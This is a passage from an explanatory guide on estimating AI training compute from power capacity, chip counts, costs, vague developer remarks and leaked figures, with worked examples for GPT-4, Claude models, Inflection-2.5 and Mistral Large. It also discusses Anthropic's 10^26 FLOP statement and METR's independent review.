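Rounding also adds error, especially in the early years. A reported 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, an error of up to 25%, while the same rounding changes 1.9 GW by less than 3%.

Colossus offers a rough test of the power figures because outsiders know more about its chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that it has roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), about 30,000 GB200s, and a capacity of around 300 megawatts (MW). By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, that many chips would need about 350 MW. An analyst who knew only the 300 MW capacity and the mix of chips would therefore have underestimated the number of chips by about 15%.

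The estimate also depends on whether a reported power figure is the site's capacity or its actual draw. Epoch AI says average power draw during training is typically around three-quarters of the peak, so an analyst who mistook the draw for the capacity would undercount the chips by about a quarter.

From electricity, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 90% confidence. It separately estimated 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, using typical rental prices. The close agreement is good evidence that the conversion works, since the two methods share few inputs. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 384,000 from electricity and 506,000 from spending, but still only by a factor of 1.3.

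The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because the company has not disclosed its capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) relies on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end of the year. Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips, which are cheaper. Epoch AI's final estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

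Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, provides a separate check. The campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rents large numbers of chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

Analysts also use satellite images, which can show how big a data centre is and when construction finished. They use this to estimate the site's power and then how many chips it has. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, along with a third party's estimate, to put GPT-4.5's cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Evidence about one site is often more useful than a company-wide total, because it limits how much compute a run could have used if it took place entirely at that site. But some companies can spread a run over several data centres, and images don't show what the chips are used for.

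### From chips to a single run

Estimating the compute of a single training run from a company's total chip stock is the weakest step. OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2024, running for 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But OpenAI also needed chips to serve users, test ideas and train other models, so this figure is very weak evidence of the compute used for any model it released.

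Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments starts from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted the full $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion on training and research compute.

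It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between about the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, running time and rental price, its final run would have cost about $1.2 billion. The other models add roughly half a billion dollars at the top of their ranges, assuming 40% utilization and $3 per H100-hour. That leaves about two-thirds of the $5 billion for experiments, unreleased models and other research, and more moderate assumptions would leave a larger share.

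The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection, and nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes "training" from "research". But only a very large error would overturn the conclusion that most of the money went to something other than final runs.

An analyst also can't apply this split directly to a company's stock of chips, because annual spending shows how much computing a run used over the year but not how many chips it used at once. A run that takes 10% of a year's compute could occupy 10% of the chips all year or 40% of them for three months. To estimate a particular run, the analyst needs to know its share of the chips and how long it lasted, which a company-wide budget doesn't show.

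The split also changes from year to year. Epoch AI says that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research in 2025, whereas research had a larger share in 2024. Using Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not separate training from research, so even with official figures, the share used for training has to be guessed.

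### The guesses for Claude Mythos

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used this kind of reasoning to guess the training compute of Claude Mythos shortly before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he speculated that it had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP, "based on Anthropic's overall compute supply". He gives no calculation and presents the piece as best guesses, some of which will be wrong.

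A more explicit version of the argument starts from the 1 to 2 GW that each leading company had in late 2025 and supposes that one training run got 300 MW of it. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips. Either set has an 8-bit peak of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization for three months (about 7.9 million seconds), this gives:

> (4 × 10²⁰) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶) = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

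The conversion from power to chips is the safest part. Epoch AI's figures would make 300 MW of Trainium2 chips worth about 226,000 H100-equivalents, only 13% more than the calculation assumes. The other inputs have much less behind them. Anthropic has not said that Mythos had 300 MW, that its training lasted three months or that it used 8-bit numbers. A utilization of 40% in 8-bit is also about twice what DeepSeek-V3 achieved against the same kind of peak. Changing these assumptions has a large effect:

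| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 300 MW, three months, 40% of the 8-bit peak | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 600 MW instead of 300 MW | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 150 MW instead of 300 MW | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Two months instead of three | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% of the 8-bit peak instead of 40% | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 150 MW, two months and 20% together | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

All the alternatives are plausible, and they span a factor of 12. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic wanted to use as much compute as it could gather. A company might instead choose a smaller run to make the model cheaper to serve or to free up chips for experiments.

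Both guesses come out near 10²⁷, but their agreement is weak support for the number because they start from roughly the same information about Anthropic's total capacity. They show that Anthropic probably had the capacity for a run of that size, but not that it carried one out. The company's later remarks give some reason to doubt that it did. In December 2026 it said that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, though it did not say whether Mythos was among them.

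## Turning vague developer statements into numbers

Developers who keep their training details private still comment on them, as Dario Amodei did on the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These comments are valuable because the speakers have access to the true figures. But the wording usually fits a wide range of values, and the speakers rarely explain what they counted.

An analyst can turn a remark into an estimate in five steps:

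1. Copy the exact words, with the speaker and the date. Paraphrases often lose a qualifier such as "most" or "pretraining".
2. Work out which input the words limit. It may be the running time, the number of tokens, the cost or the total itself.
3. Write down the lowest and highest values that a truthful speaker could describe in those words.
4. Put both values through the formula, with ranges for any other uncertain inputs.
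5. Note what the speaker left undefined, such as whether the figure includes post-training.

The third step is a judgement about language, and analysts can reasonably disagree. Writing down the range lets others see the judgement and substitute their own.

### "Trillions of tokens" and "months" of training

Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on "trillions of tokens". The plural means at least 2 trillion. A developer that had used much more than 20 trillion would probably say "tens of trillions", so 20 trillion is a reasonable upper end. The counting formula gives:

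> 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An analyst who needs a single number should multiply the two ends and take the square root, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴. That figure is wrong by at most a factor of 3.2 in either direction, whereas the ordinary average, 6.6 × 10²⁴, could be 5.5 times too high.

The model's date can narrow the range further. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B each used about 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen3-8B used 36 trillion. For a recent model from a large developer, 10 to 36 trillion tokens is therefore more realistic than 2 to 20 trillion. That range gives 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all above the first single-number estimate.

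"Trillions of tokens" may describe the size of the dataset before any repeats. A developer that makes three passes over a dataset of 5 trillion tokens could truthfully report either 5 trillion or 15 trillion.

"Months" is narrower, since it means at least two and few developers would want to occupy their best chips for much more than six. If the analyst knows the cluster, the estimate therefore spans only a factor of 3. For example, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would perform 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months and 6.2 × 10²⁶ in six. The range widens if the developer is also vague about the cluster. "Tens of thousands" of H100s could be 20,000 or 90,000, and running them for "months" at the same utilization would give from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

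Sometimes the speaker's other numbers show what "months" meant. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a pretraining run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would need 800,000 H100s running for months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the larger run would take 2.1 × 10²⁷. At 40% utilization, 800,000 H100s would finish it in about 77 days, so "months" meant about two and a half months.

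A later statement can also make an earlier one more precise. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it said it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". In November, Amodei described the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical opinion blog, quotes both. The first phrase sets only a minimum of about 30 days. The second allows 42 to 91 days, depending on the exact dates. It also gives analysts a start date for the run, which they will need to estimate the run's length when the model comes out.

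The release date is a weaker guide to when training ended. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. An analyst who assumed that training ended shortly before the June release would have added about four months to the run, which could double the compute estimate.

### From a cost to a compute figure

Converting a cost into FLOP takes one more step than the hardware formula. The analyst divides the cost by the price of using one chip for an hour, which gives chip-hours, and then continues as usual:

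> training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak throughput × utilization

Epoch AI assumed $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilization in its analysis of OpenAI's spending. With those inputs and the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 offers a mild test of that rate. Its widely quoted training cost of about $6 million would buy 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 14% below the counting formula's result of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The agreement is partly luck. The assumed price of $3 per chip-hour was too high, since DeepSeek used $2, but the assumed 40% utilization was also too high, and the two errors partly cancelled. DeepSeek's figure also shows that a reported "cost" may be a calculation from an assumed rental price, not an amount anyone paid.

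The only direct evidence of the training compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, was a remark that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. That phrase usually means at least $30 million, although some people would use it for $20 million. Someone describing a cost much above $90 million would probably say "about a hundred million". The table shows how much compute different amounts would buy at different prices and utilizations.

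| Cost | $3 per hour, 30% utilization | $3 per hour, 40% utilization | $2 per hour, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| $30 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| $50 million | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| $90 million | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of its range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The inputs in the table are illustrative and may not be the ones Epoch AI used, but they come close to reproducing its range. The lower end matches $30 million at $3 an hour and 30% utilization. The upper end requires a more favourable case than any in the table, such as $90 million at $1.60 an hour and 50% utilization. That is possible because large customers get discounts and Anthropic also uses Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips.

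It is unclear whether "to train" in Anthropic's remark covers only the final run or also failed attempts and experiments. Anthropic later published figures showing almost the same pretraining loss for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the two models may share a pretraining run. If they do, the cost of 3.7 Sonnet might include that run or only the later work. If it includes only the later work, the model's total training compute would be higher than the cost suggests.

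The cost almost certainly excludes Anthropic's general research. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. A run that cost $30 million to $90 million would be 2.5% to 7.5% of that, so an analyst who treated company-wide spending as the cost of one model would overestimate its compute by more than a factor of ten.

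Epoch AI had better information for Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral. It combined the known training cost with a price from the cloud provider Scaleway to estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization, that is about 7.7 million H100-hours.

Knowing the cost removes the factor of 3 between $30 million and $90 million, but the price and the utilization are still uncertain. If the price is between $2 and $3 and the utilization is between 30% and 50%, the result spans a factor of 2.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cost is also vague, the result spans a factor of 7.5. Epoch AI labels both estimates low-precision.

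The estimate for Mistral Large is probably too low because it relies on a provider's advertised price. If Mistral paid a third less than that, the same money bought 1.5 times as many chip-hours as the advertised price implies. Epoch AI also used details of Mistral Large in its estimate for Mistral Large 2, so an error in the price may affect both estimates.

### "40% of the compute of GPT-4"

Some developers describe a model's compute by comparing it with another model's. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by 0.4 gives:

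> 0.4 × (2.1 × 10²⁵) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The compute estimate for Inflection-2.5 is 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it inherits any error in that estimate. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, then Inflection-2.5 also took twice as much as estimated. Rounding matters much less. If "40%" could mean anything from 35% to 45%, the result changes by at most about an eighth in either direction.

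Epoch AI listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 8.4 × 10²⁴. Inflection had directly reported the higher figure for its previous model, Inflection-2. Because Inflection-2.5 scored higher on a range of benchmarks, Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much compute.

That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because developers can also improve a model with better data or methods. It would be much safer if Inflection built Inflection-2.5 on top of Inflection-2, since the total would then include all of the earlier model's pretraining. The correction is only 19%, much smaller than the uncertainty about GPT-4. It matters mainly because Epoch AI was compiling a list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Inflection-2.5 made the list only after the correction.

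OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so Inflection probably didn't know it and may have calculated the 40% by dividing its own total by someone's estimate for GPT-4. If so, an analyst should multiply the 40% by that estimate, not by Epoch AI's. If Inflection assumed 2.5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, for example, the total for Inflection-2.5 would be 1.0 × 10²⁵. That would fit Epoch AI's correction, but there is no evidence that Inflection used that number.

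Epoch AI also uses GPT-4 as a reference point for some of its Claude estimates. It considers Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet similar to GPT-4 in training compute. It reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of 3.5 Sonnet, and that the larger Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Benchmarks and a statement about cost also support the figure for 3.5 Sonnet, so an error in the GPT-4 estimate would only partly affect it. But each comparison adds uncertainty, and Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4 speculative.

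### Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute needed to train Claude. IT之家 reported him as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some much less. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post mainly about the company's pretraining loss. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the post repeats the compute figure.

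Within a day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the limit as applying to Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that McCandlish had written "Most of the Claude models we released this year", and had added that these included some that pushed the frontier. McCandlish's wording implies only that some of Anthropic's best models are below the limit, not most of them, as the paraphrase implies.

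"Most" means more than half. If Anthropic released 12 models in 2026, five could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by any amount and the statement would still be true. Small models also count as much as large ones. Anthropic's range that year ran from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable and Mythos, so the exceptions could easily be its largest models. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Several releases may also share one pretraining run, so a majority of the models could come from a minority of the runs.

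The limit apparently includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN's second-hand report of a clarification Anthropic made on X. If the limit had covered only pretraining, a model that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining could have used almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. It's less clear whether the limit includes generating synthetic data or training a teacher model. If Anthropic trained some of its cheaper models on Mythos's outputs, as Nesov suspects, counting that compute too could put them above 10²⁶ FLOP.

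Analysts can't tell from an upper limit how far below it a model's training compute was. McCandlish gave an indirect clue when he said that Anthropic's proposal to lower a regulatory threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP might bring more Claude models under regulation. That makes sense only if some Claude models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or if Anthropic expects to release such models.

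The table compares the statement with four outside estimates. The one for Mythos is Ryan Greenblatt's guess from Anthropic's total computing capacity.

| Outside estimate | FLOP | Does Anthropic's statement contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Epoch AI) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | No. It is below the limit, and the model came out in 2025. |
| Claude Opus 4 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Not directly, because the model came out in 2025. |
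| Claude Opus 4.x (Nesov) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Probably, for the versions that came out in 2026. |
| Claude Mythos (Greenblatt) | About 10²⁷ | No. Mythos may be one of the exceptions. |

The statement makes the estimate for Opus 4 look high. Developers usually increase training compute over time, so it would be surprising if Opus 4, a 2025 model, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and most of its successors took less than 10²⁶. But Opus 4 was Anthropic's largest model when it came out, and the company may since have found ways to reach the same performance with less compute.

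Nesov accepted that his own guess had been too high, and his revision shows how one vague limit can change several inputs at once. He had assumed that Opus 4.x had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained it on 120 tokens per parameter. He now guesses 450 billion and 60. The counting formula gives:

> Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × 120 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP
>
> After: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × 60 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

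Nesov also switched his assumption from 8-bit to 16-bit training and halved the cluster, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. These changes are consistent, because a quarter of the operations at half the speed needs half as many chips. But many other combinations would also keep the total below 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's statement gives no reason to prefer this one. Nesov had other evidence about the model's size, mainly Anthropic's revenue from serving it.

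Nesov then also cut his guess for Anthropic's next large model by a factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although McCandlish had said nothing about that model. The revision is sensible if Nesov overestimated both models for the same reason, but Anthropic didn't disclose the new figure.

McCandlish's general remark that outsiders overestimate training compute is credible for guesses that start from Anthropic's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, those chips together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the company's total capacity is a very poor guide to a typical model's training compute.

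### Why developers may want to sound large or frugal

A developer that is raising money or recruiting has a reason to make its training runs sound large. Elon Musk's statements about the size of Colossus and Grok-3's tenfold increase over Grok-2 advertised xAI's resources as well as its model. Inflection, by contrast, was competing with much richer companies and benefited from suggesting that it could approach GPT-4 with less than half the compute.

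Anthropic had reasons to make its compute use sound low in December 2026. Its shares had started trading on Nasdaq two weeks earlier, and investors like a company that gets more from each chip. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but acknowledged that it can't see their data. He was also arguing that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. A low compute figure for highly capable models supports that argument.

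But other parts of the statement go against Anthropic's commercial interests. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively. He also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to propose it.

A company can also become more willing to disclose information after a rival does. Kaplan's post replied to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which had published OpenAI's pretraining loss the month before, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Without his post, OpenAI's data would have been the only data in a debate about how to slow AI development.

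Tech Trenches makes a more sceptical argument about Anthropic's delay to its next model. The company described the delay to investors as a business risk before its share listing, and to the public as a safety measure afterwards. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so nobody can check the dates. Outsiders can't check the compute figure either.

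Developers are more likely to choose a flattering definition than to state a false number. For example, DeepSeek's $6 million figure left out R1, and Musk's ratio for Grok-3 covered only pretraining. Analysts therefore gain more by finding out what a developer counted than by adjusting the figure for the developer's presumed motives.

### What a reviewer inside the company can add

An outside reviewer with access to a developer's records can ask what a figure includes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually wide access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave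 the reviewers data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute for each. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff.

Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was "confident" that faster scaling of Anthropic's training runs was not the cause, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR didn't publish a compute total that analysts could put in a database.

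That finding fits McCandlish's later claim that many recent gains came from better algorithms. It is also a reason not to assume that a sudden improvement in Claude means a sudden increase in compute. But it concerns how fast compute grew, not how much any model used, so it doesn't confirm the 10²⁶ FLOP limit. Training compute could have kept growing at its earlier rate throughout the period.

The report also gave the months when three unreleased models finished training. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Such dates are rarely public, but Anthropic had METR identify the models only by these codenames, so outsiders can't yet connect them to a product or a cluster.

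Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say whether anything had been removed and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but METR says they have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

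McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A month later, he decided that the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP was worth disclosing despite the drawbacks. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider every compute figure too sensitive to publish, and may be more willing to give a rounded limit than to explain its methods.

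METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such reviews, although AI companies give it free access to their models. A similar check on training compute could show outsiders whether a figure was too high or too low without revealing the exact number.

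Access doesn't remove all the uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its view of what might hold back Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detail. A compute total should be easier to verify, since it depends mainly on records of chips, hours and tokens. According to IT之家, Kaplan has proposed that developers let outside auditors work inside their companies to verify measurements the public can't check. Such an auditor could confirm that the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning, and say whether Mythos exceeded it, without disclosing anything about how Anthropic trained the model.

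## Using leaks and second-hand reports

A leak can supply the inputs that a developer withholds, but the developer doesn't vouch for them, and outsiders often can't tell who first provided them. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose compute estimate comes from leaked figures. Analysts have used that estimate as a reference point for other models, such as Inflection-2.5.

### What leaked about GPT-4

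OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training hardware or training compute. In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said the model combined eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

On 10 July, SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed report by Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Its introduction credits "many sources" without naming any. The figures were for paying subscribers only, but by the next day people had copied them to Twitter and Pastebin. One of these copies, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives the following:

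| Input | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100) |
| Running time | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | About 32% to 36% |
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion, mostly in 16 experts |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, including repeats |
| Training compute | About 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Most people who cite the SemiAnalysis figures have probably seen only a copy, such as *GPT-4 Tokens*, and copying adds errors. *GPT-4 Tokens* says the model performs about 560 trillion operations to generate a token, but at two operations per active parameter, the correct number is 560 billion. The page also mixes the leaked figures with someone's opinions, including a guess that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand.

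### Checking the leak with both formulas

The leak includes enough detail for both the hardware formula and the counting formula. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Using the middle of the ranges for running time and utilization, the hardware formula gives:

> 25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The counting formula gives:

> 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

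The figure for active parameters also fits the rest of the leak. Each token passes through two experts of 111 billion parameters each and about 55 billion shared parameters, for a total of about 277 billion.

This match is suspiciously close, so it may not be strong confirmation. The two formulas differ by less than 1% here, even though every input is rounded. For DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its chip-hours, they differed by about 15% under ordinary assumptions. Most likely, somebody calculated some of the leaked numbers from the others.

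The leaked utilization is the figure most likely to have been calculated from the others. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives 32% for a 100-day run and 35% for a 90-day run, almost exactly the leaked range. SemiAnalysis or its sources may have multiplied parameters by tokens to get the total, then worked out what utilization the hardware must have achieved. If so, an analyst who puts that utilization back into the hardware formula is just reversing the division, and getting the same total doesn't show that the leaked figures are correct.

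The check still has some value if the facts about the model and the hardware came from different people. If the token count had been three times too high, the implied utilization would probably have looked impossible or very odd. A true utilization of 34%, for example, would have appeared as 102%. But outsiders don't know which source supplied which number, or whether one person supplied them all.

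The leaked cost fits less well. The copy lists $63 million at $1 per chip-hour, which works out to 63 million chip-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips. That is slightly longer than the stated 90 to 100 days, but the difference is small enough to be rounding.

### Fewer chips, the same total

In June 2024, SemiAnalysis published a different chip count. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, kept the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the running time of 90 to 100 days, but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s. With a fifth fewer chips doing the same work in the same time, each must have worked harder:

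| Running time | Utilization with 25,000 A100s | Utilization with 20,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 35% | 44% |
| 95 days | 34% | 42% |
| 100 days | 32% | 40% |

The change also undermines the 2023 copy's claim that utilization was "extremely low", which it partly blamed on frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. A utilization of 42% isn't low, since Patel and Nishball themselves give 40% as the 16-bit utilization that leading developers reach on newer H100s.

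If the total had been calculated from the hardware, a lower chip count should have reduced it. At 34% utilization, 20,000 A100s would have performed only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. The unchanged total is further evidence that it was calculated from the parameters and tokens. An analyst who combines the older chip count with the newer utilization gets 2.7 × 10²⁵, which neither version supports.

Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *A Really Big Computer*, accepted the original hardware figures but published a higher total. He said that 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days came to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total requires a utilization of nearly 50%, a figure he didn't state. It is close to 100 times GPT-3's training compute, while the SemiAnalysis total is only 68 times. Patel and Wong say that OpenAI "wanted to scale 100x" from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but this is weak evidence for the higher total, because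 100x was a goal and may not have referred to compute.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but calls the estimate speculative. It says it based the figure on the hardware and the running time, using "secondhand reporting" for both. Running 25,000 A100s for 95 days at 33% utilization gives the same figure.

Epoch AI's figure and SemiAnalysis's should count as one piece of evidence, because they very likely share their main inputs. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) is an Epoch AI article that takes its training times from the institute's database, and it gives the same 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 as SemiAnalysis. Lee also calculates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. If Hotz's total is right, it could do only about 16.

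### Questions to ask about a leak

Five questions help an analyst decide how much weight a leaked figure deserves:

- Could the original source have known the number, or only guessed it?
- Do several reports have separate sources, or do they repeat one another?
- Are the numbers physically possible, and do they fit what is known about the hardware?
- Do they describe the model that the developer released?
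- Has the developer confirmed, denied or corrected them?

The reports of GPT-4's size from Hotz and SemiAnalysis may not be independent. The Decoder described the SemiAnalysis report as "confirming most of the already known information" from people such as Hotz, and the totals are similar, at 1.76 trillion parameters from Hotz and about 1.8 trillion from SemiAnalysis. But Hotz described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, while SemiAnalysis described 16 of 111 billion. Since 8 × 220 and 16 × 111 are almost equal, one account may be a garbled version of the other, or both may come from the same rumour.

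The difference matters because compute depends on the active parameters. If each token passed through two of Hotz's larger experts, about 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50% more than the leaked total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software project PyTorch, supported Hotz's account, writing that he "might have heard the same" and that such information "is passed around". This suggests that the rumour was common among well-connected researchers, but many of them could have heard it from the same person, so their support doesn't settle the question.

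The fourth question makes a smaller difference. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI added image input after text-only pretraining by training on about 2 trillion more tokens. At 280 billion active parameters, that would take another 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 15% of the total. The leaked total seems to leave this out, so it fits the text-only model better than the version that accepts images.

The Decoder found no statement from OpenAI about Hotz's claims. A company that routinely keeps such details secret has little reason to correct a false rumour, so OpenAI's silence is very weak evidence for or against the claims.

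### PaLM 2: numbers from internal documents

The leak about Google's PaLM 2 has a clearer origin. At the model's launch in May 2023, Google gave no parameter count, and the only technical details it offered were its software and the type of chip, as TechCrunch reported. A week later, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. CNBC took both numbers from internal documents that it had seen. If the model was dense, the counting formula gives:

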